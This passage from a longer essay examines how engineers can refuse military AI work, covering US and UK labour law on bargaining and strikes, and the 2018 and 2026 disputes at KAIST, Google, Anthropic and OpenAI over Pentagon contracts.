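The closest parallel to an AI model on a classified network is the Hawker Hunter. When the East Kilbride workers began their boycott, Chile already had its jets and had used them in the coup, so the workers could withhold only maintenance. The boycott still mattered because engines wear out with use and no other factory could overhaul them. An installed model doesn't wear out, and when it becomes outdated, the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers. A boycott by one company's engineers would affect the customer as it did Chile only if changing suppliers were very slow or expensive.

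Software workers also can't hold on to the goods as the Scottish workers did. Once a company has delivered a copy of a model, its staff hold nothing that the customer needs back. They have more control if the model runs on the company's own computers, because somebody has to keep the service going. But other employees can usually do that from another office, and an engineer who shut the service down would be committing sabotage rather than declining to work on it.

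Fulton could read the customer's name on a card, but a programmer who improves a general cloud service may not know who will use the work, much like a docker at Gioia Tauro who sees thousands of unmarked containers pass. The dockers' experience suggests that outsiders can supply some of this information, since journalists and campaigners identified both the ammunition links and the steel. But to refuse as narrowly as the dockers at Fos did, programmers would need to know which piece of code the military customer uses, and a published contract seldom reveals that.

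In other respects, software workers are better placed than machinists. At a large technology company, military contracts bring in a small share of revenue, and an engineer who leaves a military project can use the same skills on a civilian one, so she needs a conversion plan less than Lucas's staff did. But engineers at companies that sell mainly to armed forces have the same interest in the next contract as Boeing's machinists.

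Software workers can find outside support too. A court sided with South African dockers. In September 2025, the port authority in Ravenna turned away two lorries of explosives bound for Israel after the mayor and the regional government asked it to, according to The New Arab's *Italian port blocks arms for Israel as worker protests mount* (2025). Courts and local officials can stop a lorry much more easily than a file transfer, so software workers' useful allies are more likely to be journalists, investors and civilian customers, who can make a contract costly to the company, as Polaroid's critics did.

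In military AI, the closest equivalent to dockworkers is probably the small group of engineers with security clearances who install and update models on classified networks. A company can't quickly replace them, because a new clearance can take months, so the customer would notice if most of them refused. But unlike Fulton, who ended up with a Chilean engine by accident, these engineers applied for clearance knowing who the customer was, so they are among the employees least likely to object.

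## What labour law lets workers bargain and strike over

The workers at East Kilbride and the dockers at Fos could refuse military goods because they had physical control of them. Engineers seldom have that control, so they may want a binding agreement with their employer instead. In both the United States and Britain, a union almost certainly cannot make an employer negotiate over who its customers are. It has a better chance of winning each member a right to decline military work, because that demand concerns what the company can require of its staff.

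### What American employers must negotiate

Under the National Labor Relations Act, an employer whose workers have chosen a union must bargain with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Neither side has to make a concession. The leading case on bargaining over other subjects is the US Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Wooster Division of Borg-Warner Corp* (1958).

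Borg-Warner, a manufacturer, had refused to sign any contract unless its union accepted two clauses. One required the union to let all employees, members or not, vote on the company's last offer before it called a strike. The other named only the local branch in the contract and left out the national union the workers had chosen. The workers struck for about six weeks, then gave in. The Court held that the company could lawfully propose both clauses but could not make them a condition of agreement, because neither dealt with terms and conditions of employment.

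Lawyers therefore distinguish mandatory subjects from permissive ones. On a mandatory subject, such as pay, the employer must negotiate, and the union can hold out and strike. Either side may raise a permissive subject, and a clause on it is enforceable if both agree, but neither may block the rest of the contract to get it. If military contracts are a permissive subject, a union can ask a company to drop its Pentagon contracts, but it can't refuse to sign a pay deal until the company does. Justice John Harlan, who dissented in part, could not see how anyone could bargain over a point without being free to insist on it. He feared that negotiators would argue less forcefully in case arguing hard was treated as insisting, and a union with an ethical demand has the same reason to be careful.

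The Court took a fairly broad view of mandatory subjects of bargaining in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964). A California paper company had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff to save about $225,000 a year. The Court held that the company should have negotiated first, and upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. The contractor's staff did the same work in the same plant, so a duty to negotiate would have restricted how the company ran its business only slightly.

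Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but worried that employers might now have to negotiate over any disagreement with their staff. In a separate opinion that two other justices joined, he excluded decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control" from the duty to bargain, such as investing in labour-saving machinery or closing the business. He also distinguished the case from larger questions such as "what shall be produced". The majority in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981) later drew on his reasoning. That case is the closest the Court has come to deciding whether a union can bargain over a customer.

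First National Maintenance was losing money on a contract to clean a nursing home in Brooklyn. When the home wouldn't raise the weekly fee from $250 to $500, the company ended the contract and dismissed about 35 workers. Their union asked for time to negotiate, and the company refused. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. Where a management decision affects whether jobs continue, the employer must negotiate only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. The Court thought that managers often need speed and secrecy, and that a union could use compulsory talks to cause delay.

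The cleaners lost their jobs because of their employer's decision about a customer, and the employer still didn't have to negotiate it. When an AI company accepts a military customer, usually nobody loses a job, so a union's claim to negotiate would be weaker. The Court limited its ruling to closing part of a business for purely economic reasons. But it also listed the choice of product among decisions with only an "indirect and attenuated impact" on employment, and a union would struggle to show that the choice of customer is different.

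A union could argue that weapons work stigmatizes its members and harms their future careers. That harm is real but probably too indirect to make the contract a mandatory subject of bargaining. The union would have a much stronger claim to negotiate over specific consequences for staff. If a military contract required engineers to move to another city or work nights, the company would probably have to bargain over the moves and the hours. If the contract made a data centre a military target, the union could demand better protection for the people inside.

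### Refusing work to punish someone else

American law also restricts strikes over the conduct of a third party. On 9 January 1980, Thomas Gleason, president of the International Longshoremen's Association, ordered members to stop handling Soviet cargo in protest at the invasion of Afghanistan. Allied International, an American company that imported Russian wood, had to cut its purchases substantially and sued the union for damages.

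The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 1982 that the dockers' action was an illegal secondary boycott, in which a union pressures a neutral business to stop dealing with someone else. The union wanted nothing from the importer, the shipping line or the company that employed the dockers. The Court refused to make an exception for political boycotts because it thought political and labour aims would often be hard to separate. It also held that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect the boycott. An American union that organised a refusal like the one at Fos could therefore face a large claim for damages.

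A strike by an AI company's engineers against its Pentagon contract is harder to classify, because their union would have a quarrel with the company itself, which chose to sign. The dockers were also refusing to work for their own employer, but this did not help them because they made no labour demand of it. A union that only wanted to keep AI from the armed forces would be in much the same position. If it also wanted to change what its members had to do at work, it would have an ordinary dispute with their employer.

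### Recognition and strikes in Britain

In Britain, unions can strike over more subjects than employers must negotiate. The *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* limits bargaining under statutory recognition to pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other matters. A union can therefore win legal recognition through a ballot and still have no power to make the employer discuss military work.

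Unions can avoid this limit if the employer recognises them voluntarily and agrees to bargain over more subjects. The Central Arbitration Committee's guide *Statutory Recognition* explains that the two sides can reach such a deal even after the union has applied for recognition. An employer that expects to lose a ballot might prefer a voluntary deal, but it has little reason to give the union a say over which customers it serves when the law would require it to discuss only pay, hours and holidays.

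The Employment Rights Act 2025 made recognition easier to win without widening what it covers. Since 6 April 2026, a union applying for recognition has not had to show that most of the workers would probably support it. To win a ballot, it needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, according to the government notice *Upcoming changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Previously, its supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the bargaining unit, the group of workers it wants to negotiate for. In a unit of 1,000 where 500 people vote, a union now needs 251 votes, whereas the old rule required 400.

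A union still needs 10% of the unit as members before it can apply, but ministers can now lower this threshold to as little as 2%. Employers can no longer dilute a union's support by hiring during the process, because people who start work after the committee receives the application have no vote. Lewis Silkin's *Will the Employment Rights Act mean a new dawn for trade unions* (2026) suggests this rule responds to complaints about tactics in a recent high-profile case. The new rules apply to the unions that applied for a ballot at Google DeepMind in November 2026.

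On 30 October 2026, unions gained a right to request access to workplaces. Bowery's *ERA reforms in depth* explains that access includes digital communication as well as visits, and that a union can request it even if it has few or no members there. If the employer won't agree terms, the Central Arbitration Committee can set them. Digital access could matter a lot at a technology company that has closed its internal mailing lists, as Google did. From 1 January 2027, employers are also due to start telling new workers in writing that they have the right to join a union.

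Strikes depend on a separate rule. A union that calls a strike persuades its members to break their employment contracts, and the employer could normally sue it for that. Oxford University Press' *Additional chapter* on trade unions notes that the law gives unions immunity only for action "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute". The 1992 Act defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain subjects. These include terms of employment, dismissal, the allocation of work and discipline, but not the employer's choice of customers.

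A dispute can concern events abroad, but only if its outcome is likely to affect one of those subjects for the people taking action in Britain. Engineers in London who wanted to strike over a foreign war would have to show how the dispute bears on their own work, because anger about the war isn't enough to make a strike lawful.

Judges can interpret the definition strictly. In September 1998 a London hospital trust obtained an injunction against a series of strikes by Unison, a public-sector union that wanted guarantees for staff when a private consortium took over some services. The judge found that the dispute was not about current terms and had a "wholly political flavour". The Court of Appeal upheld the injunction, largely because the union also sought guarantees for future workers whom another employer would hire. If a union can't strike over future jobs at its members' own hospital,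 it is unlikely to succeed with a strike over how a foreign army uses software.

The 1992 Act also removes immunity from most secondary action, meaning strikes and other industrial action by workers whose employer isn't a party to the dispute. Staff at a cloud-computing supplier therefore can't lawfully strike in support of engineers at an AI company. The rule could even obstruct a strike within one corporate group. If engineers in London work for a British subsidiary and its American parent signs the Pentagon contract, the subsidiary could argue that their dispute is with a different company.

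### One contract, two demands

Suppose a union represents 1,000 engineers at an AI company that analyses drone footage for the military. The union demands that the company cancel the contract. When the company refuses, the union demands that any engineer be free to decline work on the contract without losing pay, promotion or her job.

| Question | Cancel the contract | Let each engineer decline |
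|---|---|---|
| Must an American employer negotiate? | Probably not | Probably |
| Can an American union strike for it? | Probably not lawfully | Probably, unless it has agreed not to strike |
| Must a British employer negotiate under statutory recognition? | No | No |
| Can a British union strike for it with immunity? | Probably not | Probably, after a valid ballot and notice |

The first demand concerns the company's relationship with its customer and would decide what everyone at the company could work on, including engineers who want to do military work. The second would leave the customer contract unchanged and determine what the company can order an engineer to do and how it can punish her for refusing. In *First National Maintenance*, the Court described work rules as almost entirely a matter between employer and employee. Stewart likewise listed limits on dismissal and the assignment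 of work among subjects that employers already had to negotiate. In Britain, the second demand can be the subject of a trade dispute because it concerns the allocation of work, discipline and the terms of the employment contract.

In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. Britain's Court of Appeal found no trade dispute and granted an injunction. But Lord Denning suggested that there might have been a trade dispute if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused.

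In a 1982 case about a shipping boycott, however, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn a dispute with no real connection to employment into a trade dispute by demanding that the employer write the union's aim into workers' contracts. Parliament narrowed the definition the same year by requiring a dispute to relate wholly or mainly to the listed subjects, not merely be connected with them. A union would therefore be wise to show that some members want to decline the work and would be satisfied if it continued without them.

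The employer's best argument is that a right to refuse can amount to a veto. If only 60 of the 1,000 engineers have the necessary security clearance and 40 decline, the company can't staff a team of 50, and managers would say that the union was choosing their customers. A court might be more sympathetic to the employer if the union had recently demanded that it cancel the contract. The union could reply that a pay rise can also make a contract unprofitable, yet employers clearly must negotiate over pay.

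How secure the right is also depends on its legal form. If it exists only as a company policy, managers can usually withdraw it. An American union can negotiate it into a collective agreement and enforce it, usually through arbitration. British collective agreements don't normally bind the employer and the union in law, so a British union would want the right written into each engineer's own contract.

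The clause would also have to define the work that an engineer can refuse, which is difficult for general-purpose software. British abortion law, for example, lets medical staff with a conscientious objection refuse to "participate" in abortions, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that this covered hands-on work but not the supervision of other staff. If a court read an AI company's clause the same way, an engineer could refuse to tune a targeting model but not to maintain the servers it runs on. A useful clause would therefore list the customers or uses it covers and specify how directly the work must serve them. It would also require the company to tell engineers who the customer is, and to offer other work at the same pay to those who refuse.

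### Who risks what

A student who pledges not to take weapons jobs has the least legal exposure. She breaks no contract, and no employer can discipline her, though recruiters may hold the pledge against her. An employee who signs the same pledge must break either her promise or an instruction if her manager assigns her military work. Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted" activity, so it generally doesn't protect someone who refuses alone for reasons of conscience.

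Even a group may lose protection if its members keep working but refuse the military tasks. American law generally treats this as a partial strike, which it doesn't protect, because the workers are collecting their pay while choosing which duties to perform. Engineers might therefore be safer walking out altogether than refusing only the military work. This gives them a strong reason to negotiate a right to refuse such work before they turn any down.

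Resigning is lawful too, as long as the employee gives any notice her contract requires and keeps the company's secrets. She loses her income, though, and may not qualify for unemployment benefits. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that Indiana had violated Eddie Thomas's freedom of religion by denying him benefits. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, had quit when his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. He had been willing to make steel that might end up in weapons, but the Court declined to judge whether the line he drew was reasonable. An engineer with a secular objection to the same work could not rely on that ruling.

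US law gives petitions considerable protection, but how much depends on their subject. In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a union newsletter that urged workers at a Texas paper company to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution and criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The Court held that employees could hand it out in non-working areas of company property outside working time, even though the company controlled neither issue and already paid more than the minimum wage. But it added that some speech may be so "purely political" or so remote from employees' interests as employees that the law doesn't protect it.

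Whether the Act protects a petition against a military contract could therefore depend partly on what the signers ask for. If they object only that the war is wrong, the employer can argue that the petition has nothing to do with employment. They would be safer if they also asked for a right to refuse the work and for protection from punishment. The Act does not protect supervisors in either case, and some senior engineers could count as supervisors. Workers whom Google dismissed after a protest in 2024 have asked the federal labour board to treat their action as protected. British law protects people who take part in union activities at appropriate times, but has no equally general protection for employees who sign a petition without a union.

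Striking is usually the riskiest option for workers. Americans can strike without a union, and in *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962) the US Supreme Court protected workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without first making a specific demand. But those workers were objecting to their own working conditions, and an employer may be able to dismiss engineers who strike purely over a customer's conduct. Even in a lawful strike over pay, an American employer can hire permanent replacements, as Boeing began to do in 2025. If a union has promised not to strike during its contract, members who walk out usually lose their legal protection.

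British strikers are better protected if their union has immunity and follows the procedure. The union must hold a ballot and then give the employer 10 days' notice, down from 14 before the Employment Rights Act, according to the government's *Repeal of the Trade Union Act 2016 factsheet*. A successful ballot now authorises action for 12 months instead of six. The Act also removed a 12-week limit on strikers' protection from dismissal. The change applies to ballots and notices dated on or after 18 February 2026, according to Shoosmiths' *Employment Rights Act imminent changes to trade union relations*.

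That protection depends on the strike being part of a trade dispute. If a court decides that a strike is mainly about a military contract, the union can face an injunction and damages, and its members lose their special protection from dismissal. Workers who walk out without their union's backing generally can't claim unfair dismissal at all.

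## Pledges, petitions and resignations at AI companies

AI workers who object to military contracts have mostly signed letters, made pledges or resigned, avoiding the legal risks of a strike. They hoped that embarrassment or the fear of losing scarce staff would change their employer's mind. In 2018 these methods won concessions within days or months. Employees at several companies tried them again in 2026, but by then the Pentagon was prepared to punish a supplier for refusing.

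### KAIST's promise

The South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems in February 2018. Korean media suggested that the centre was working on unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted KAIST's president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and organised a boycott when the president did not do so. The boycott letter, reproduced in Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, had 56 signatories from 30 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. They pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until the president made the promise.

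KAIST responded within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Walsh called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it.

The boycott produced a public promise, but it is unclear whether it changed any research. KAIST's president said the university had no intention of developing autonomous weapons, so he may have been describing existing plans. The researchers had asked only for an assurance, so they had no way to check what the centre did next. KAIST could still keep its partner and work on any weapon that stayed under human control. Walsh was broadly satisfied but still had "a few question marks" (Fortune, 2018).

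KAIST could meet the researchers' demand without giving up any money, so the boycott is weak evidence about disputes in which the employer would have to turn down a contract.

### What Google gave up in 2018

Google employees signed a letter against the company's contract for Project Maven. They asked Google to end the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", as quoted in Eaves (2018), *Tech workers revolt*. Hundreds of academics wrote in support of them in the same week that a small group of employees resigned, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*.

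Google published AI principles less than a week after announcing in June that it would not renew the contract. It promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. The promise was narrower than the staff had asked for, because Google could still sell the armed forces anything else.

In October Google also left the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, as GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley’s Conscientious Objectors* recounts. Managers had been nervous about the bid for months, and a 2018 Defense One article was titled *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon’s Giant Cloud Contract Quietly, Fearing An Employee Revolt*. Google said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles, and also that it lacked some of the required government certifications. The protest probably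 contributed to this second withdrawal, though Google might have lost the contract anyway.

The Pentagon took the loss of Google seriously. In late June, about 50 defence officials received an internal memo, obtained by the Center for Public Integrity, that read, "We have stumbled unprepared into a contest over the strategic narrative." The department asked a board of technology executives to propose ethical principles for military AI and chose disaster relief as the first major project of its new AI centre. Officials had also been discussing whether to tell military engineers more clearly that Pentagon policy allowed autonomy in weapons, but the dispute at Google halted those talks, at least temporarily.

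The effects of stigma on one military customer, the Defense Department, are unusually well documented. The department needed civilian engineers and thought it had to win them over. Joshua Marcuse, who managed the ethics review, said that AI experts "have to choose to work with us" and needed a verifiable commitment that they would be "the good guys". But he didn't expect the review to change the existing policy on autonomous weapons.

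### Who took over Project Maven

After Google's announcement, more than a dozen large defence firms offered to do the work. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the data-analysis company Palantir joined the project soon afterwards and became its main industrial partner. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion, compared with a cost of about $70 million for the whole project in 2017.

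Every regional command of the US military now uses the Maven software, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The deputy defense secretary made it a programme of record in March 2026, which gives it stable funding (DefenseScoop, 2026). A book review in Lawfare says the software reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president earlier that year.

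Google's withdrawal from Maven did not keep this capability from the United States for long, though it may have delayed it. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, warned in 2018 that without the best engineers the department would pay "somebody who is far less capable" to build a worse product. He was trying to persuade engineers to take part, so his warning is weak evidence that the product did get worse. Nobody knows how good Maven would have been by 2020 if Google had stayed.

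The result looks better for employees who only wanted to avoid taking part in the work. They stopped contributing to Maven, and for more than six years they worked for a company that had publicly ruled out weapons work.

### The exclusions disappear

In 2018, Google staff won weapons and surveillance exclusions in the company's AI principles. Google then rebuilt its military business and competed with Amazon and Microsoft for defence cloud contracts. In February 2025 it removed the exclusions, which management could do without asking staff because they were company policy.

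Some internal restraint survived. In February 2026 Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal was among those selected. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but Bloomberg News saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Such refusals usually leave no public trace, so there may have been others.

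### "Any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic, already a supplier, had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court's account. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

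The government had normally reserved this label for foreign opponents, such as companies linked to China, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. The label worked much like stigma in Link and Phelan's sense, because the government had the power to act on its disapproval. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, though MeriTalk reports that they could still use it elsewhere. The government was now making it costly for a company to restrict military work, which engineers had once tried to make embarrassing.

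Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, because the Pentagon had made parallel designations under different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | The judges refused to pause the other designation |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful |
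| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Two of three judges upheld the other designation |
| 13 October | Appeals court in Washington | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin thought the government was punishing a critic. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) reports that in March she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the law allowed the government to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that in August she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, which she reasoned it would hardly have done if it truly feared sabotage.

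In April, the judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but declined to intervene (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In September, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk covered by the law. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that this reasoning gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thinks it probably will, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

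The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in the Maven software. Anthropic's refusal caused the department some trouble, since replacing the products took about six months. By September the department had also announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, had said the department would never again rely on a single AI provider. Anthropic's managers showed that a company can refuse, but the next company to do so will probably have less leverage.

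### Letters in 2026

Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to keep limits on military AI. They accused the government of using each company's fear that its rivals would give in. They argued that this could work only while the companies didn't know "where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

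The companies faced Granovetter's problem. If each would hold out only when enough others did, reliable information about the others could keep them all from giving in. But the signatories could reveal only employees' views, not their managers' plans. OpenAI's managers announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired.

Nolan describes dissent among OpenAI's staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT in response. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance, while Google's later contract did not. The backlash may have won OpenAI's critics somewhat better terms, but OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract, and other clauses could weaken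 the guarantee. Employees also had help from customers, and a company that sells to the public can't easily ignore its customers.

Google avoided much of this attention. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic feud could help Google* (2026) reported that Google was quietly expanding its unclassified work for the Pentagon while OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public. Some defence officials were reluctant to rely on Google for more. The New York Times reported in March that they remembered its withdrawal in 2018 and worried it might back out again. Several Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to the concern.

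In 2020 Belfield judged that activism had paused relations between the US military and technology companies, and had perhaps complicated them lastingly. The officials' hesitation suggests that the complication has lasted. Their hesitation also gave Google's managers a reason to resist the next protest, because a supplier that gives way to its staff looks unreliable to a military customer. The protesters' victory in 2018 therefore made another concession riskier for the company.

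On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject the classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The organisers said Google had proposed contract terms to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. They thought these terms could not be enforced, because nobody at Google could see what happened on a classified network and Pentagon policy barred outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. So they wanted Google to refuse all classified work for the time being.

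Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). In 2018, two months had passed between the letter and the company's decision, which gave the protest time to grow. The 2026 letter arrived as negotiations were ending, so it could hardly have influenced them, though managers had known about staff objections since February. Google never clearly told employees that it was negotiating, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many still hadn't heard of the deal a week later.

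The contract dropped Google's proposed limits and, by Bullock's reading, also requires Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Google publicly said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). In 2018, it could not have pointed to so many rivals doing the same.

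### The autonomous-weapons pledge meets a contract

In 2018 thousands of people also signed a pledge not to "support" or take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its founders, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, signed individually, as did Google's Jeff Dean. Signing committed them to little new at the time, because Google's principles already ruled out such weapons.

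Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to use the pledge to stop the 2026 deal. He later published an account of his campaign, but it is one participant's version and omits most of what people told him in private, so nobody else can check some of his conclusions.

Turner doubted that Google would care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned. He thought that AI teams depend on a handful of people who are very hard to replace, and he concentrated on one of them, Dean, who is Google's chief scientist and helps lead the development of its Gemini models. Turner expected Pichai to give way if Dean threatened to leave. He chose not to organize a larger group of senior staff to threaten resignation together, because management could break it up by offering a few of them large bonuses. His plan would therefore fail if Dean decided not to act.

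About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to oppose a deal without limits. Dean signed the court brief for Anthropic, breaking publicly with Google's silence. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that Dean could take to Pichai. It would have required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. Google could still have worked on missile defence and logistics. A seven-person body would have reviewed contracts, and an annual report to AI staff would have listed each time management overruled it.

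Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account they never did. After Google signed, Turner resigned without another job.

Turner infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. But the contract would also lack those limits if Dean had pressed Pichai hard in private and lost. Dean, Hassabis and Legg stayed, and according to Turner, none of them has publicly explained how the deal fits the pledge.

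Whether the signers broke the pledge depends on what it means to "support" a weapon. Google agreed to supply a general-purpose model, and its contract states that autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight are not an intended use. One Google researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and too large to run on a drone. Turner replies that Google is giving its best AI to a military that wants autonomous weapons, and has given up any right to object to how the military uses it. He thinks signers should explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, withdraw from it openly, or quit. The first two options would require very little sacrifice, so the signers' silence is harder to defend than their decision to stay.

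The pledge would have been less ambiguous if signatories had promised to leave any employer that sells AI to an armed force without an enforceable ban on autonomous weapons. That promise would have been much easier to test, but far fewer people would have signed it.

Turner found campaigners outside Google cautious too. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, a leading opponent of autonomous weapons, what Google and OpenAI should do. Russell called the pressure on Anthropic an "extortion racket" and said the association hosting the conference would probably poll its members on whether to take a position. Turner says the poll never happened and the association made no statement. Its interim director told him it could not act before Anthropic's deadline. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration partly explains the silence, and the treatment of Anthropic had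 made such fear reasonable.

Few people resigned. Turner knew of one other person who had left Google over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, and the press later profiled the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori. Because Dean and Hassabis stayed, these departures didn't test Turner's theory that losing one irreplaceable person would change Google's decision. They were also too few to test his belief that 100 ordinary resignations would achieve nothing.

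### Should engineers have this power?

Some people think engineers ought to lose disputes like these, because voters can remove a government that defends the country badly but can't remove Google's employees. If a few hundred employees could decide what the armed forces may use, they would have power over national defence without having to answer for the consequences. The Trump administration made a similar complaint about Anthropic's managers, accusing them of trying to dictate military policy, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon also considered Anthropic's limits unnecessary because laws and military policies already addressed the same issues.

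This argument also has a practical side, because a commander needs to know that software will work in an emergency and can't wait for its supplier to decide whether it approves of the mission. Lynch argued in 2018 that AI would enter warfare whatever Google's engineers did, which is the familiar replacement argument. He also argued that worse software could put soldiers in danger, which would make the objectors partly responsible for mistakes that better engineers would have prevented.

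A company that declines to sell something doesn't overrule a government that can buy it elsewhere. The Pentagon kept Maven after Google left, and it replaced Claude after Anthropic refused its terms. The objection that such refusals are undemocratic therefore has little force when a refusal only keeps the refusers out of the work. It becomes much stronger if only one company can supply a vital system, because that company's staff would then have something close to a veto. Engineers who hope to deny the state a capability need a better answer to the objection than engineers who only want a different job.

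"Any lawful use" also gives the executive wide freedom where Congress hasn't acted. Congress is far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Legal experts told Nolan that the law already lets agencies buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance. Someone who wants elected representatives to decide might reasonably accept a supplier's limits until they do. Turner's proposal allowed for this by letting the review body retire its standards if Congress passed substantial legislation on the same uses.

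A government's right to decide on defence doesn't oblige any particular person to help. Many democracies let conscientious objectors refuse to fight even during conscription. The Pentagon can choose suppliers that accept its terms, as it did in 2026. Lin objected to its punishing a company for disagreeing, not to its choice of suppliers.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis gives a different reason for staying and working with the government. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, its founders obtained a promise that the armed forces would not use its technology. He later spent years trying to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. He concluded that formal safeguards don't help much. In *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him, he says that even a governance board would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". He also thinks that limits set years in advance will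 probably be in the wrong places, and that someone who has earned the company's trust can help decide each question as it comes up.

He has also defended working with governments, arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that democratic values may not prevail. He thinks Google's principles haven't really changed, because a project's benefits must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

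The theory of selection partly supports Hassabis, because if everyone with doubts about military AI resigned, only those without them would be left to negotiate the next contract. The drone-swarm contest also suggests that people inside Google can sometimes stop a project.

Turner replies that an insider who takes part in the decision faces the same pressure as a board would, but also has shares in the company, friends among its managers and no duty to tell anyone how the decision was made. Unlike the 2018 principles, a promise to weigh benefits against harms rules nothing out in advance. The classified deal, which Turner considers the clearest test so far, contained no binding limits.

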